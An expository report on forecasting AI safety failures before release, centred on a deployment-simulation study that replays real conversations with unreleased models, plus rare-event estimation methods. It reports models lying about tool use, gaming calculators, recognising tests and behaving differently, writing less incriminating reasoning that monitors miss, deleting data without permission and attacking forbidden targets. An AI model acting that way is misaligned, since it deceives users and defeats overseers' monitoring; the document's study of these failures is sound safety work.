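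The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a stable design can give false confidence. Boeing modified the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, partly so that airlines could avoid costly simulator training. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. Half a century of experience with the 737 provided good evidence about the unchanged parts but almost none about MCAS. As Barkett and colleagues describe, Boeing gave the software more authority over the aircraft during development and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable, and Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Faulty sensor data then caused MCAS to force down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019.

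Downer's explanation also implies that only some industries can copy aviation. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even rare faults eventually appear, and society has been willing to keep flying after each crash. Shuttle engineers had two fatal accidents to learn from in thirty years, and only 22 flights on which to apply the lessons of the second.

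## Simulated AI deployments whose forecasts were checked after release

The Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years. People can hold millions of conversations with a popular AI model in far less time, so its developer can soon count misbehaviour as rare as once in 100,000 replies. This lets the developer forecast many failure rates before a release and compare them with field data a few weeks later, which reactor and spacecraft analysts could never do.

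In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues simulated deployments of OpenAI's models and checked the forecasts after release. They call the method deployment simulation.

### Replaying old conversations with an unreleased model

The method has six steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
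2. They delete the current model's reply and everything after it.
3. The unreleased model writes a new reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. Another AI model, the grader, checks every reply against written instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
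6. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 regenerated replies as harassment, the forecast is that 20 in 100,000 real replies will contain harassment.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but a match doesn't show that the grader's rates are accurate. A grader that misses half of all harassment will do so both times, so the forecast could match the field data perfectly while both were half the true rate. For misaligned behaviour, such as lying about completed work, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that this may stop working if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

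The simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation and keeps the old model's earlier replies, so it could miss problems that develop as a user and the new model respond to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4 and took place one to three weeks after its release in March 2026. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, outside software that calls the models directly, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore reflect ordinary ChatGPT use and are weaker evidence about settings where a model can do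 more damage.

### When the forecasts were frozen

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech, and nine concerned misalignment or awareness of being tested. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models had been in use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. The full paper explains that the team registered two sets of forecasts. It registered the first on 6 March, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the GPT-5.4 outcomes until 21 April, so the outcomes could not have influenced either set. The main results use the April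 forecasts, which OpenAI did not have when it decided to release the model.

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. The second came from Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI safety test made of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. This second forecast was available for nine kinds of forbidden content.

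To compare forecasts, they used a score based on how probable each forecast made the observed outcome. If a forecast gives a rate p and the observed rate is q, the score is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. They averaged this over the categories, then calculated how often chance alone would produce an advantage as large as the simulation's:

| Forecasts | Beat "no change" | Beat Challenging Prompts |
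|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| April forecasts, with errors in the rival forecasts corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts OpenAI had before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. The April forecasts seemed to beat Challenging Prompts easily, but the researchers then found an error in their figures for Challenging Prompts. Correcting it cut the simulation's average advantage by about a third. The researchers say the final result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

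Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline for exact rates. Its scores come from deliberately difficult conversations, so the researchers had to convert them into real-world rates. For each category, they fitted a line with two adjustable numbers to data from just three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 11.4.

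### How close the forecasts came

These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
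| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the forecast was within 5 percent of the new rate. Its least accurate was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a steep fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. In a sample of 700,000 replies, the forecast rate would give 12 cases and the actual rate nearly 250.

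Across all three new models and all 20 categories, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, any forecast that separates common behaviours from rare ones will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates was 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. Both were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

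The no-change forecast had a slightly better average score than the simulation. The simulation did badly on fabricated facts, which affected the score most because they were the most common behaviour. Without that category, the simulation would have scored better. A typing error at first hid this weakness. The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was.

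A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know what will get worse, and a forecast of no change can't show that. Of the 20 rates, 11 changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast on eight of them. It was closer on only three of the nine that changed by less.

The simulation was also good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among the nine kinds of forbidden content, there were 13 such changes over the three releases. The simulation got 12 right, or 92 percent, while Challenging Prompts got 7. Three of the six changes that Challenging Prompts missed were on extremism, where no model had failed any of its test conversations, so it predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the gap narrows to 9 against 7 out of 10. Over all 20 categories, the simulation got 84 percent of the large changes right.

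### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur requires knowing to look for it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, when nobody was tracking it. The researchers later simulated that release, and their automated audit found the behaviour. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations across these releases, so the audit's success rests on a single case, and that behaviour was fairly common.

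The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would bring no new kind of misaligned behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. The figure assumes that any behaviour appearing at least ten times in the 700,000 replies audited would be detected. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about one in 200 samples. The researchers allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the probability of missing any of them by chance is at most 5 percent. The calculation covers sampling error, but not the possibility that ten examples of a new behaviour are reviewed and not recognised as a problem.

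A related monitor that OpenAI uses on its coding agents provides some evidence on that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 97.6 percent of the monitor's verdicts were correct on 21 real transcripts that staff had judged serious. Researchers then removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate a type nobody had thought of. The monitor still flagged 95 percent of serious cases as at least moderately bad, but it rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious. Human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious, so they could have missed many of the rest.

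### Unfaithful replays and changed users

A forecast can fail because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The users' messages were then the right ones, so any remaining gap from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. Written as ratios,

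forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in the rerun) × (rate in the rerun / real rate).

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of an unfaithful environment. Suppose the forecast is 2 per 100,000, the rerun gives 5 and the real rate is 20. Changed conversations then account for a factor of 2.5 and the environment for a factor of 4, so the forecast is a tenth of the real rate. The errors can also cancel. If the forecast had been 20, with the same rerun and real rates, it would have been right because the two errors, each a factor of 4, would have acted in opposite directions.

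Most of the largest errors came from the environment, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software than ChatGPT uses, a mismatch they have since fixed.

OpenAI's later results support this. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a rerun of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations in which estimates for forbidden content were typically off by a factor of only 1.2, with much of the error consistent with chance. But this tests only the environment. According to the card, OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

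Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the next models, it forecast 8.6. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new grader and simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment between them, so most of the drop must have come from the change in measurement. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old grader and simulation running until it has checked the forecasts it made with them.

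Changes in the conversations caused little error, but this offers limited reassurance because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did similar things for similar users. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities. Conditions also drift while a single model is in use. For a typical category, the weekly rate varied more during a single release than between releases, although some of this may reflect adjustments OpenAI made along the way. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

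OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that followed a larger change in how a model was used. Staff began using a model trained to work on long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. Replaying short conversations with earlier models would have given this model few chances to fail in the same way.

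### Models that recognise a test

The crews in the Halden control-room simulator knew that no reactor would melt, so analysts had to hope that the crews behaved as they would in a real plant. A similar problem arises when AI models notice that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real conversations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1 in 10,000, and running more tests will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate.

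*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on some alignment tests, but misbehaved about 8 percent of the time when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested.

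A model's awareness of being tested can also grow during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* compares an early and a late version of a model from one training run. The early version showed awareness of being tested in 2 percent of cases, and the late version in 20.6 percent.

Replaying real conversations should make a test harder for the model to recognise, because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor its behaviour.

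| Measure | Real conversations | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The separate copy recognised almost every ordinary test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. By these measures, GPT-5.2 behaved as though the simulation were real use.

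Later results with coding agents are less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that replayed 54,218 coding tasks OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work. Astra may have noticed signs that the tasks were simulated, or it may be quicker to suspect a test. The original work came from a mixture of older models, so researchers would need to compare Astra's simulated tasks with its own real ones to tell which explanation is right.

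The simulation's main forecast was that Astra would be safer than Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The tasks in which Astra said it suspected a test cannot explain the difference either. Even if Astra behaved perfectly in those tasks, which made up 9.6 percent of its total, its flag rate in the others would be only about 1.1 times its overall rate. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol.

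A harder objection to answer is that the monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's. It detects misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only half of Astra's, the two models would be about equally dangerous, and nothing in the simulation rules this out. But OpenAI's tests of the models' actions also favour Astra. In one, researchers planted a tempting but forbidden target among very difficult hacking tasks. Sol attacked it 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did.

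But Astra may have recognised some of those tests too. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra scenarios designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of them, depending on how long it reasoned, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour in these scenarios were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

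### Simulating the tools an agent uses

Coding agents are also harder to replay because they act on the world. A single task can involve hundreds of commands that read files, change programs or contact other computers, and those files and computers have changed by the time of the simulation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the simulation is meant to forecast.

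OpenAI uses a second AI model, the simulator, to imitate the tools by writing a plausible response to each command the agent issues. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, for which they could recover the full state of the code. They gave the simulator a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a searchable collection of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

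To measure realism, OpenAI showed another model two versions of the end of a task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A perfect simulation would fool this judge half the time. The simulator fooled it 11.6 percent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it. OpenAI also reran GPT-5.4 on its own tasks with simulated tools. The rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, though only just within the margin of error.

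The judge may have failed to tell simulated scenes from real ones because it was a poor judge. The simulator and the judge in this test were both based on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had spent eight rounds tuning their instructions. In the later Astra simulation, the judge was the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and it picked the simulated version 42.6 percent of the time. The tasks and the agent had also changed, so a better judge is only one possible reason for the drop. The judge also assesses whether a scene looks real, while a forecaster needs the simulated agent to misbehave as often as it would in reality.

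The simulator is least reliable when the new model does something the old one never did. If both models run the same command, the simulator can copy the real response from the record. If the new model tries to bypass an access control that the old model did not try to bypass, the simulator has to invent a response because none was recorded. The simulation therefore contains the least real data about new behaviour, which is what developers most want to learn about.

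There is little field data on this part of the method. OpenAI has compared simulated and real rates for GPT-5.4 in coding, but it has not published a check of its coding forecasts for GPT-5.5 or Astra against those models' later behavior.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so they would have to take its forecasts on trust. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could be used in place of those conversations. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

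The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing.

In a companion post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95 percent of the forecasts from public data were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as false claims about tools or finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3 percent consist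 only of a greeting, so they give a model few opportunities to misuse a tool or misreport a long task.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies by how often another model found fault with their replies. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking by Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke severe misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Ordinary faults might therefore be a good guide to severe ones, which would make counting common misbehaviour far more useful for estimating catastrophic risk. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that ordinary faults largely determine the Petri scores too, and they do not know which explanation is right.

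### Waymo's simulations and its crash record

Driverless cars also have published simulations and extensive field data. In 2021, engineers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations in which it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and in 32 of the 39 (82 percent) in which it replaced the other driver. Overall, it avoided the crash in 84 of 91 simulations, or 92 percent.

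By mid-2025, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 100 million miles without a human driver. The company reported about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. This percentage measures something different from the simulation's percentage, so it doesn't directly confirm the simulation.

The simulation started from human crashes, so it could not include new crashes that the software might cause where a human would have driven safely. If human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance, software that avoids 92 of them but causes 30 new ones would have 38, a reduction of 62 percent. The road record includes both the crashes the software fails to avoid and the new ones it causes. It also covers different cities, later software and mostly non-fatal crashes, while the simulation covered only fatal ones. American drivers have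 a little over one death per 100 million miles, so Waymo's record was still too short to show much about fatal crashes.

An earlier Waymo report, from 2020, came closer to forecasting a rate. It covered about 6 million miles of driving in Arizona, almost all with a trained person ready to take over. Whenever that person took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The simulations produced 29 collisions. Together with 18 real ones, that made about eight per million miles. This total included even the lightest contact, so it cannot be compared with later figures for serious injuries.

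Waymo's road record is good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, though the estimate for human drivers is uncertain because many minor crashes go unreported. The record is little evidence that Waymo's simulations were accurate. To test them, Waymo would have to forecast how many crashes of a given severity a particular version of the software would have per million miles on particular roads, then compare that forecast with the actual rate under the same conditions.

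### Frequent behaviour under similar use

OpenAI's study comes much closer to meeting that standard, because it counted the same behaviours in the same way before and after release. Its GPT-5.4 results also give a rough measurement of the adjustment factor that reactor analysts usually have to ask experts to estimate. More than half of the 20 forecasts were too low. Fifteen were within a factor of two of the real rate, another four were within a factor of four, and one was off by a factor of 21.

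A developer releasing a similar chat model to similar users could reasonably rely on such a forecast if it were well below the rate the developer could tolerate. If that limit were 100 cases of some behaviour per 100,000 replies and the simulation forecast 10, a tenfold error would still be acceptable, and 19 of the 20 forecasts had smaller errors than that. A forecast of 70 would be little help, because an ordinary error could put the real rate on either side of the limit.

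That record covers one company, one family of models and behaviours common enough to count. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, but a failure that rare could still happen many times a day in a widely used model. The forecasts also cover only the model's replies, so they estimate how often a model helps with violent crime, for example, but not how often anyone is hurt as a result.

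## Estimating AI failures too rare to appear in a simulation

Suppose an AI model does something disastrous in 1 of every 10 million conversations. Before releasing a model, a developer can replay old conversations with it, as OpenAI does. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. With 700,000, the number of GPT-5.4 conversations that Williams and colleagues studied, the chance would be about 7 percent.

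Measuring a failure's rate takes many more conversations than seeing it once. If the rate p is 1 in 10 million, 30 million conversations would contain three failures on average, but a count of three is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 48 million to 1 in 3.4 million. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percent takes roughly 100/p conversations, or a billion. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 100,000 would also raise about 300 false alarms in the 30 million conversations, alongside the three real failures.

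Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of rare failures with far fewer samples by oversampling dangerous cases, extrapolating from the worst cases in a small sample, or calculating the probability from the model's internal workings.

### Oversampling dangerous cases

In importance sampling, an analyst deliberately draws too many of the cases that are likely to go wrong, then gives each one less weight to undo the distortion. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves deleting files, and the model wipes the wrong data in 1 in 10,000 of those, for an overall rate of 1 in 10 million. An ordinary sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 100 that involve deleting files, and almost certainly no failures. If the analyst draws all 100,000 from conversations about deleting files, about ten will fail. Such conversations are 1,000 times as common in this sample as in real use, so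 each failure counts for 1/1,000:

estimate = 10 × (1/1,000) / 100,000 = 1 in 10 million.

With ten failures, the statistical error is about a third. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million conversations to do as well.

The smaller sample is enough only if we know which conversations are dangerous. If the model also wipes data in 1 in a million of all other conversations, the true rate is about 11 times the estimate, and this sample cannot show that because it includes none of those conversations. Drawing half the sample from them would hardly help, because finding no failures in 50,000 conversations would rule out only rates above about 1 in 17,000.

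An analyst can also sample many replies to the same request. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one request may get thousands of refusals and one harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, 10,000 times each, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries to 74 percent of the requests.

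To find such answers sooner, they create an unsafe version of the model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They draw k replies from this version and calculate

risk = (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if an AI judge classifies reply x as harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. The method requires the model's weights, a set of requests and a reliable judge. The unsafe version must also be able to write anything the original could. The output is a probability of harm for each request.

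These estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 samples are only enough to check probabilities above roughly 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those samples contained a harmful reply. Some of the method's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to check this way.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested estimates for much rarer events. They retrained a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original's behaviour. In most of their tests, the event was a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) appearing in a short text. They could calculate the true probability of such an event from the model's next-token probabilities, without waiting for the token to appear.

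Tests on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, covered events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in texts of 50 tokens. The method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95 percent of the time, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. With retraining included, the method reduced computation about 950-fold. It also worked on Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion parameters, in texts of 10 tokens. It did less well when the event required three particular tokens in any order, reducing computation at most 11-fold. For the more common of these events, it took more computation than ordinary sampling.

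Yang and colleagues warn that the retrained copy may miss some routes to a failure even when its samples look consistent. Suppose a failure happens by route A with probability 1 in 100 million and by route B with probability 9 in 100 million. The copy takes route A frequently but route B only once in a million samples. If 1,000 analysts each draw 1,000 samples, about 999 of them will miss route B and get an estimate ten times too low. The remaining analyst will get an estimate about 900 times too high. The average of these estimates is correct, so statisticians call the method unbiased, but a developer normally sees only one estimate.

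Errors in the weight p(x)/q(x) can also compound over long tasks, because the weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is off by 1 percent in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of 1.6 after 50 tokens and by a factor of more than 10⁴³ after 10,000. Yang and colleagues tested texts of up to 50 tokens, but an AI agent can write many thousands in a single task.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a small sample

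A good estimate of the risk from one request may be little help in predicting the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. The model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of responding harmfully to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 percent chance for the worst rewording. A developer therefore also needs to know how dangerous the worst request among many thousands will be.

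Extreme-value statistics offers a way to estimate this. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to what they call elicitation probabilities. A request's elicitation probability p is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert each p into a score s = −ln(−ln p) and assume that, among the highest scores,

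ln(share of requests scoring above s) = a × s + b.

The method fits a line, with parameters a and b, to the ten highest scores in the sample, then extends it to rarer requests. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000, the top 1 percent of requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the highest is 10⁻⁴. As requests become ten times rarer, the size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold step, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore elicit the failure about 1.7 percent of the time. If the highest probability in the sample had been three times higher or lower, a line through these two points would have given about 6 percent or 0.3 percent.

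Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten:

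| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from a sample of 1,000 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

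For the highest elicitation probability, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If the typical error of a factor of 50 covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent would have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Some error is unavoidable because the worst request in a batch depends on chance. The new method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve, so it is safer as well as more accurate.

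The researchers also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, varying the instructions that gave the model a role, such as health assistant. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on a bell curve. No forecast in the study covered more than about 1,000 times as many requests as the sample, and the sample always came from the same source as the requests being forecast.

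Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful reply, rather than of the fixed sentence. They used 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. This was an easier test, because the remaining group was only 2.3 times as large and contained rewordings of the same original requests.

### Calculating the probability from a model's internals

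Oversampling needs examples of the failure, and these may be impossible to find. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 binary digits. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible. But hashes behave like random numbers, so the probability that a random input produces the chosen hash is easy to estimate at 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

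Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that hopes to estimate the risk of catastrophe in a similar way. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a method that starts with the model's weights, a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and a mathematical description of the inputs the model might receive. The analyst describes how the activations in the first layer vary, for instance by their averages and correlations, and calculates how each later layer changes that description. The analyst then uses the final description to get the probability that the detector fires, without having to find an input that causes a catastrophe.

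The estimate depends on assumptions about how activations vary together. In one of the center's examples, an output counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once, each caused by an internal feature that is active 1 percent of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 1 in 10⁴⁰. But if one unusual kind of input activates all 20 features and makes up one in a million inputs, the probability is at least 1 in a million. Analysts would make the same kind of mistake if they treated a reactor's two emergency pumps as independent.

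Wu and Hilton tested early versions of the idea on language models with one, two and four layers, estimating how often random text would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, which they had established with 4.3 billion samples, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. The better of the two internals-based methods splits each recorded activation into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them in every possible pair. This can turn 65,000 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates using true probabilities for other tokens, which a developer would not have.

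In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while the recombination method overestimated them. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, nine steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance give a probability of 1 in a billion. The method's estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low because the assumed spread of activations was wrong. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates.

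The Alignment Research Center has since outperformed sampling, but on much simpler networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied untrained networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. With the computing needed for about 5,700 ordinary samples, they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30 percent. Their method outperformed the alternatives almost down to 1 in 57 million. Its accuracy depends on the weights being random, but training gives them structure. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key unsolved challenge.

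### What more computing could fix

More computing reduces random error in all three approaches. It also helps find dangerous contexts that are rare but present in a developer's records. Williams and colleagues argue that if the replayed conversations are representative, covering the ways a model can fail mostly requires replaying enough conversations and auditing the replies well. A developer with billions of stored conversations could find a trigger that appears in 1 in 10 million of them by replaying 30 million.

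Replaying more old conversations cannot reveal failures that involve a new tool. Suppose a developer lets a model make payments, users ask for this in 1 percent of conversations, and the payment goes badly wrong in 1 in 10,000 of those. That adds 1 in a million to the failure rate, which is ten times the rate in the file-deletion example. No estimate based on the old conversations would include it. The developer can write test conversations about payments, but has to guess how common each situation will be. Calculations from a model's internals also need that guess, because they start from a description of the inputs the model will receive.

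An extrapolation fails if the tail changes shape beyond the sample. Suppose 1 request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always defeats the model's safeguards. A sample of 1,000 has only a 2 percent chance of including it, so the analyst would probably still forecast that the worst of 100,000 requests succeeds 1.7 percent of the time. But there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of those requests contains the phrase and succeeds every time. Testing 150,000 requests would probably expose the phrase. However, if attackers then shared a different phrase online, it could become common within days, and a larger sample of earlier requests would not have predicted that.

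More computing might even help detect a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. The Alignment Research Center points out that such a model will probably mistake a test for real use occasionally. Suppose it would cause a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 real opportunities, and mistakes 1 test in a million for a real opportunity. Its failure rate in tests is then 1 in a billion. Yang and colleagues have estimated probabilities that small for single tokens. An analyst who could do the same for catastrophic actions might expose the model, provided that harmless models fail even less often. The estimate would still be a million times lower than the risk in real use.

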